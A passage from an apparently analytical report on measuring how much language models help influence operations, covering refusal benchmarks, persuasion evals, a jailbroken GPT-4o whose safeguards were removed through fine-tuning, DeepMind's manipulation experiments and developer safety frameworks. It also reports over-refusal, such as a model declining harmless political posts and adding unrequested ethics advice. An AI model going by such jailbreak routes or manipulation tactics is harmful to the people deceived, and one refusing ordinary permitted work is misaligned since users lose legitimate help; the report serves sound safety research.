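| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 90.7 | 62.2 | 28.5 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why the categories are useful. The model wrote a post every time, so a test that counted only open refusals would have scored it as 100 per cent compliant. But more than a third of its posts weakened the claim, and another fifth apparently dropped or contradicted it. An operator who wanted the original message would have had to discard over half of them.

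At the other extreme, Ministral 14B made most claims worse. In an earlier run, the smaller Ministral 8B took a claim that didn't mention weapons and added that somebody was turning deadly pathogens into weapons. Invented details are bad for readers, but they may not help the operator either, because accounts that each invent their own will soon contradict one another.

Neither bigger nor newer models were consistently safer. Mistral's three models, which range from 3 to 14 billion parameters, all complied between 87.9 and 90.7 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 complied much more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which complied about 3 per cent of the time.

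The models had no access to the web, and many of the claims concerned very recent events, so a model often had no way to determine whether a claim was true. Some of what the test counts as compliance is just a model treating the user's account of recent news as true. Somebody who runs a newspaper's social media account would want a model to do this.

Quelle and colleagues also tested only in English. They suspect that compliance is higher in many other languages, where safeguards tend to be weaker.

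### Caution and censorship that look like safety

A model that refused to write anything about politics would get a perfect score on this test but be useless to a local councillor. To find out how much of each score came from general caution, the researchers gave the models 50 harmless political claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. They also used 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. The table shows how often seven models complied, in per cent.

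| Model | State-media claims | Harmless claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76 | 99 | 92 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest compliance rate of all, but it also failed to write the post as asked for 30 per cent of the harmless claims. If the same general caution applied to the state-media claims, it would account for about a third of the 91 per cent that Haiku did not comply with:

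(100 − 70) / (100 − 9) = 30 / 91 ≈ 33 per cent

The other two-thirds would reflect some ability to tell the two kinds of claim apart. Ministral 14B had almost none, since it complied with 91 per cent of the state-media claims and 96 per cent of the harmless ones.

The 30 per cent figure probably overstates how unhelpful Haiku was. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. The judge counted this as attenuation, but a user could delete the advice and post the rest.

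In the tests on China, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with a quarter of the requests to repeat state-media claims, which made it look like one of the safest models outside Anthropic. But it was just as reluctant to write that China had suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer. Someone who read only the main ranking could mistake this censorship for protection against influence operations.

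Quelle and colleagues think censorship explains part of the low compliance of some Chinese models, but it is hard to say how much. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop in compliance on claims critical of China but still complied with two-thirds of the state-media claims, so a model can censor one country's history and repeat most other propaganda. Not all Chinese models behave this way. GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, wrote 92 per cent of the requested posts criticising China.

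The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic tested Claude on 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, and reported that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. In InfoOps Bench, however, the later Opus 5 wrote only 70 per cent of the harmless posts. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the versions differ. But Anthropic chose the requests and wrote the policy that defined an appropriate answer, and a developer is likely to score well on a test it designs itself.

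### Will a model try to persuade someone?

A chatbot that argues with people has to keep trying to change their minds, unlike one that only writes a social media post. FAR.AI, which supplied the jailbroken GPT-4o for the conspiracy experiments, built a test of whether models will make such sustained attempts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) calls this test the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE).

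The test covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless facts to incitement to serious crime. The researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of each statement. A second model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts at 20 or lower on a scale of 0 to 100. A third model classifies each message from the first as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check looks for refusals. The score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user's belief changes.

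Researchers have good reasons to measure attempts at persuasion. They could not ethically test whether a chatbot can recruit real people to a terrorist group, and simulated people are a poor guide to how real ones would react. Even a very low success rate on such topics could also do serious harm.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with 100 seriously harmful acts, it refused every time, but it tried in 59 cases when they asked it to persuade someone else to commit the same acts. OpenAI had apparently trained the model much more thoroughly to recognise requests for help with a crime than requests to talk another person into one.

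GPT-4o also played the simulated user and judged the attempts, which might have skewed the results. To check, Kowal and colleagues had four other judges assess the same conversations. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the five judges found attempts in 56 to 65 per cent of first replies on the most harmful topics, so the choice of judge changes the figure by several points but not the overall finding.

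FAR.AI then tested its jailbroken version of GPT-4o. It had removed the safeguards through OpenAI's own service for customising models, despite OpenAI's checks on what customers use for training. The standard model had refused between 9 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the type of crime. The jailbroken model refused 2 per cent of requests about mass murder and none in the other four groups. Attempts to persuade rose to at least 93 per cent in every group.

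This collapse happened on topics that most influence operations avoid. On controversial political opinions and conspiracy theories, the standard GPT-4o already tried to persuade almost every time, so the jailbreak had few refusals to remove. That fits the human experiments, in which jailbreaking GPT-4o made it barely more persuasive about conspiracy theories.

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested eight models with hostile prompts, including jailbreaks, for *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. An open-weight model with its safety training removed produced misinformation 80 per cent of the time, but even with their safety training intact, DeepSeek-R1 did so 74 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71 per cent. The gap was far wider for other harmful content, which the altered model produced 74.5 per cent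 of the time, DeepSeek-R1 30.5 per cent and Gemini 3.5 per cent. The comparison would be better if the centre had tested one model before and after the change. The report also had a contributor, Enkrypt AI, that sells AI security, and such companies benefit when models look vulnerable. Still, both tests suggest that developers have put much more effort into stopping models from inciting crimes than from writing propaganda.

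Refusal rates can also change quickly. After FAR.AI told Google about its results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025). Google then released Gemini 3 Pro. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that this model tried to persuade about 90 per cent of the time when given little time to reason before answering, and about 25 per cent when given more. Removing two sentences from the instructions lowered the higher figure to 75 per cent.

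OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied on the same topics, whatever the setting. This shows that a developer can train a model to refuse extreme requests if it tries hard enough. But both models refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests about conspiracy theories. The later GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with real people.

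### Why a refusal rate is not uplift

An operator can pick any model in the table, so the most compliant one matters more than the average. Suppose that an operator wants posts based on 1,000 state-media claims. At the rates in InfoOps Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 would write 90 of them. If a jailbreak made Haiku comply every time, the operator would seem to gain 910 posts. But Ministral 14B would write 907 without a jailbreak, so the real gain is much smaller:

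1,000 − 907 = 93 posts

This assumes that the posts are equally good. If Haiku writes better ones, the jailbreak might still be useful, but a refusal test doesn't measure the quality of the posts.

Models also have no sensible reason to refuse some requests. One claim in DisElect was that a member of Parliament had approved a new nuclear power station in their constituency, which could easily be true. Another 200 requests were only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town. Williams and colleagues say that models should not necessarily refuse these requests, and they doubt that safeguards inside the model can solve the problem on their own. They suggest looking for patterns of misuse across many requests.

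According to OpenAI, the operators of the Chinese data-centre campaign asked for comic strips about the price of electricity capacity, based on a genuine story in a regional newspaper. A teacher could have made the same request, so the developer has to look at the rest of the account. These users had also uploaded a report on how to run social media accounts without getting caught. A test that sends one request at a time gives the model none of that context.

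A high compliance rate doesn't show whether the content would work, either. Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro measured the model's willingness to manipulate people separately from its effect on them. Kowal and colleagues report that the model was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier versions, but that Google saw no evidence that it was better at it. They read the same data less favourably, because the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 and the study was too small to settle the matter.

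### Do refusals matter when open-weight models comply?

The case for refusals is that they push operators towards worse tools. Open-weight models lag some months behind the best hosted ones, and someone has to install and run them. Altering a model can also damage it, as may have happened when CopyCop moved to private models. A government agency can pay for servers and technicians, but a political consultant with only a laptop and little time might give up or settle for cruder material.

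Refusals also make persistence conspicuous. An operator who needs 50 usable posts a day from Claude Haiku 4.5 would have to send over 550 requests at its compliance rate of 9 per cent:

50 / 0.09 ≈ 556

The money would hardly matter, but Anthropic could easily spot an account that makes hundreds of rejected requests a day about Russian, Chinese and Iranian talking points. The same operator would need only about 55 requests to Ministral 14B, and nobody would be monitoring them if the model ran on a private machine.

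The argument about worse tools is weaker than it used to be, at least for short political texts. Ministral 3B is small enough to run on an ordinary computer and complied 88 per cent of the time. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik simulated entire influence campaigns, mainly with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that complied with 78 per cent of the requests in InfoOps Bench. Some runs had up to 100,000 simulated users, and the campaigns moved their opinions in the intended direction. Simulated users are weak evidence of how real people would respond, but the experiment shows that an openly available model can do the work of a campaign's operator.

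The argument against relying on refusals is that they may only move operators to models that no company can monitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations and other abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. It could not have done this for an operator using a private copy of Ministral.

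Whether a refusal helps depends partly on what an operator does after losing access. Suppose that an operator could publish 100 posts with a hosted model, and 80 with a private one. If the hosted model refuses, the operator switches and publishes 80. If it complies, suppose the developer has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the operation and banning it before anything appears. When a ban ends the campaign, the average output is lower than with a refusal:

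0.7 × 100 = 70 posts

But a banned operator can also switch to the private model, and then the average is higher than with a refusal:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 posts

These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument for letting operators stay where the developer can see them is weaker than it sounds. If operators would switch to another service when banned, complying with their requests gives them more output and gives the developer only information. That information might still be worth having if it helps platforms remove the accounts.

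Developers refuse some requests, fulfil the ones that look ordinary, and investigate accounts that behave suspiciously. The best public example is the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but according to OpenAI, the user's later status report covered five of the plan's six parts. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the user kept using ChatGPT, and the report led OpenAI to the accounts.

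The campaign achieved very little. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views when OpenAI checked, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The refusal probably caused none of this. For ordinary political propaganda, I expect a developer to achieve more by investigating accounts than by teaching its models to refuse a few more requests. Refusals seem more valuable for incitement to violence, where developers can bring compliance close to zero, few honest users would notice the difference, and one success could be disastrous.

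## How could uplift itself be measured?

To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give a model to some operators, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups achieve. Most existing studies cover only part of that comparison.

### What a full study would need

Suppose researchers recruit forty small teams with experience in advertising or political campaigning. Every team gets the same brief, budget and deadline, and the researchers randomly assign ten teams to each of four sets of tools:

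- search engines and translation software, but no language model
- an unaltered open-weight model
- a hosted model with its safeguards in place
- the same hosted model with its safeguards removed

The uplift from the jailbreak is how much the teams with the jailbroken model outperform the best of the other three groups, which might well be the group with the open-weight model.

The researchers would need to know how many usable posts each team produced, whether the posts changed readers' beliefs, how many people saw them, and how easily investigators could trace them.

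Output is the easiest of these to measure, because the teams don't have to publish anything. To measure persuasion, the researchers could show the posts to volunteers. They could also test detection in private by mixing the teams' posts and account records with those of ordinary users and asking investigators to find the false accounts. The investigators would not know which teams had a model. But the exercise would have no secret client, so it couldn't show whether investigators would find one.

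Most tests of reach would be unethical. The teams would have to post to strangers under false identities, and those strangers could not consent without learning what the study was about. The researchers might not be able to find everyone afterwards to correct what they had read. A study about a real election might also affect people who never saw a post. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit caused an outcry even though its targets had invited strangers to argue with them.

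Cost rules out much of the rest. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that each group needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary, and δ is the difference to be detected. Suppose σ is 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. To detect a 13-point effect, like the one in the conspiracy experiments, researchers need about 60 people in each group. If only one person in a hundred engages and the average effect falls to 0.13 points, they need about 590,000 in each group. Surveying both groups once would cost nearly $1.2 million, even at a dollar a person.

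A local forum looks more manageable. Detecting an average effect of 2.6 points would require about 1,500 people per group. But members influence one another, so the researchers would have to randomise many separate forums instead of dividing up the members of one.

### What Google DeepMind measured

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested persuasion by its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people. There was one experiment for each combination of field (public policy, finance or health) and country (Britain, the United States or India).

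The study defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can weigh. The study measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public, from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that argued for one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had the goal of moving their support in a particular direction. The researchers instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics with half of these people. With the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants knew they were talking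 to a chatbot but didn't know its goal.

Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. They could also sign a petition and give up some of their bonus to support a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups and told participants so at the end.

The finance participants split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, people chose between two made-up supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

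The table combines the results for all three countries, as percentages calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" means someone who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened view" means someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80.

| Outcome | Read cards | Gemini, given only a goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
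|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: strengthened view | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

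Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger. In the policy experiments, 232 people changed sides after talking to Gemini with only a goal and 276 did not, compared with 174 and 379 among those who read cards:

(232 / 276) / (174 / 379) ≈ 1.83

The share of people who changed sides rose from 31 to 46 per cent, so they were about 45 per cent more likely to do so, not 83 per cent as that result might suggest.

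Gemini affected behaviour less than belief. More people staked their bonus in the finance experiments, but the differences in donations, supplement trials and requests to see a financial or health adviser were too small to distinguish from chance.

The increase in petition signing was statistically reliable, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted only signatures on the side Gemini had argued for. Gemini could therefore raise the count by winning more people over, without making them more willing to sign. Assuming nobody who started on that side left it, about 49 per cent of the card readers who finished on that side signed, compared with 50 per cent after the goal-only conversations and 52 per cent after the manipulative ones. By this rough calculation, Gemini changed people's opinions but made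 them barely more willing to act on them.

### More manipulation, but not much more success

Telling Gemini to manipulate people made it try much more often. In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. Yet in nine of the study's twelve comparisons of belief and behaviour, the two sets of instructions produced no reliable difference.

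Some tactics may have been counterproductive. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. They still suggest that a developer can't measure a model's persuasiveness by counting its manipulative replies.

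The counts are also uncertain because a language model identified the tactics. Its labels matched those of experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched those of human reviewers on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult ones.

### The cards were part of the result

The health experiments show how much measured uplift depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Gemini did little better than the cards on health, and when given only a goal, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. One reason may be that the health cards were unusually effective. They looked like reviews from members of a focus group, and 58 per cent of their readers strengthened their view, compared with 17 per cent in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may also have made it less engaging, and participants found it more repetitive on health.

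Six cards are probably not an operator's best alternative to Gemini. A skilled human writer or an open-weight model might do better, and the uplift would then be smaller than the table suggests. The study would come closer to measuring uplift if some participants talked to another model given the same hidden goal.

Results from one country may not apply to another. Participants in India differed reliably from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign up or pay for something even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combined people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so they don't show whether Gemini's advantage over the cards varied by country.

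The researchers did not test Gemini as a tool for writing material for influence campaigns. Each participant talked to a single chatbot, so the study also did not measure the effect of ten accounts that seem to agree. It supports the narrower conclusion that a leading model with its safeguards intact can be more persuasive than a one-sided leaflet in some fields.

### A simulation as a measuring instrument

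A simulation avoids the main ethical problem because no real person sees the campaign. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, describe a simulated social network in which language models play both the public and the campaign's operators. They run it twice with the same population and rules, once with the campaign and once without, and measure what they call directional lift:

lift = change with the campaign − change without it

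If a campaign is trying to lower something, such as trust in public institutions, the sign is reversed so that an extra drop counts as positive lift. If trust falls by 0.5 points with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, the lift is 0.3.

The main tests used 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two campaigns, with 10,000 simulated members of the public in every run. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was about 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects, and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions. A run with 100,000 simulated people showed only that the software could work at that size.

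The instrument's main strength is that it records each step separately. A post has no effect until a simulated person encounters it and a language model rates it as relevant and persuasive. Researchers can therefore tell whether a campaign failed because nobody saw its posts or because the posts convinced nobody. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this on a real platform.

However, the researchers partly determine the size of the effect themselves. Each time a simulated person encounters a post, the software multiplies seven numbers:

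change in belief = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The judge supplies the post's persuasiveness (p) and direction (d), and its own confidence (γ). The other numbers are the person's trust in the source (τ), an individual weight (u), a reduction for repeated posts (r) and a general update rate (λ). If p is 0.5, τ is 0.4, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the rest are 1, belief moves by 0.018 points. If the researchers set λ to 0.2 instead, belief moves by 0.036 points, although neither the post nor the person has changed.

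Olejnik and colleagues accordingly say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Another weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the posts, simulated the public and judged how persuasive the posts were, so the results may simply reflect the model's bias toward its own writing.

Google DeepMind's study also gives a reason to be cautious about simulated participants. When told to manipulate, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of its replies to them, about twice the rate with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because the two groups behave differently in conversation.

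Even within the simulation, lift doesn't measure uplift, because it compares the campaign with a run that has no campaign. Researchers could come closer to measuring uplift by adding a third run in which the simulated operators can post only as much as a team of human writers could.

### What developers do with the evidence

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of its main risks. Its first framework on preparing for dangerous capabilities tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

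OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, if tests can measure the danger, and if nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. By OpenAI's definition, a harm is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and also left it out of the capabilities it studies in case they become dangerous later.

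According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The published cases about the Godsin articles and the data-centre posts came from such investigations.

One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, arguing that it is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a biological weapon. A charity and a propagandist may want the same ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about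 the original framework, and noted that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

Google moved in the opposite direction five months later, in September 2025. It added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework and said it had developed new tests, including some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and thereby cause severe harm on a large scale. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study of Gemini 3 Pro as part of the same effort.

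Google calls this level exploratory and gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so it is unclear whether an odds ratio of 1.83 would count. The definition also covers only what happens "over the course of interactions with the model", which would fit a chatbot that argues with voters but probably not one that writes articles for an invented journalist. frontierrisk objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

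### What the European rules require

The European Union has made it harder for developers to leave manipulation out. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, but companies that reject it must prove their compliance by other means.

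Companies that follow the code must always assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios for how each risk could arise. The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

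OpenAI has therefore taken up manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet the European code. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. It describes three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that it is still at an early stage in assessing this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. The Preparedness Framework, which does not cover persuasion, also remains in use. OpenAI applied it in August 2026, when it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

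Anthropic has a similar division. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, that covers harmful manipulation and that the company uses to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains separate and voluntary, and reflects the company's own view of best practice.

### Test before release or watch afterwards?

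OpenAI has a good argument for monitoring. A laboratory test can't show whether an operator will find an audience, and most of the campaigns that investigators have exposed didn't find one. Monitoring also catches what a persuasion test would miss, such as the work reports that the data-centre team uploaded. Google makes a related argument. It recommends only moderate security for highly manipulative models because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

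The argument fails for open-weight models, such as OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies. Testing before release is therefore the developer's only chance to discover the danger in time to withhold the model.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, injuries and dollars, also fits this subject poorly. A covert campaign that tipped a close election could do great damage without killing anyone, and nobody could reliably estimate that damage in dollars. The definition therefore mostly excludes influence operations before OpenAI runs any tests. Excluding them may be a sensible way to set priorities, but it is not evidence that models add little to them.

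Both companies' baselines make it hard to isolate the effect of a new model. OpenAI asks whether a harm was possible with the tools of 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. These comparisons measure the uplift from language models in general, so a new model might look dangerous even if an operator could already download one just as good.

Each company makes some allowance for this. Google considers whether comparable models with weaker safeguards are already available. OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more cautious than the competitor. A fixed baseline is still useful because it would show the total effect of many small increases.

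OpenAI already has a testing method that would also work for measuring uplift in influence operations. For the capabilities it tracks, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may get past the safeguards. If it tested persuasion this way and gave the comparison group an open-weight model, it could estimate how much a jailbreak adds.

The table compares that kind of trial with the methods researchers already use. Its last row lists what all of them leave unmeasured.

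| Method | Output | Persuasion | Reach | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests, such as InfoOps Bench | Whether a model writes what the user requests | No | No | No |
| Conversation experiments with volunteers | No | Yes, usually soon after the conversation | No | No |
| Simulations with matched runs | Simulated posts | Depends on the researchers' settings | Simulated readers only | No |
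| Before-and-after study of a real site, such as DCWeekly | Yes, for one site | Only how credible readers found the site | No | No |
| Investigations of real campaigns | Posts that investigators find | No | Partly, from views and the Breakout Scale | Sometimes, for campaigns that somebody detects |
| Proposed trial with hired teams | Yes | Yes, among volunteers | No | Whether investigators can link accounts, but not whether they can find a client |
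| What none of them measures | How much more a real covert team produces because of a jailbreak | Lasting changes of belief in people who do not know that a campaign is targeting them | How many extra readers a model brings to a real campaign | How much harder it is to identify a real client when the operator uses a private model |
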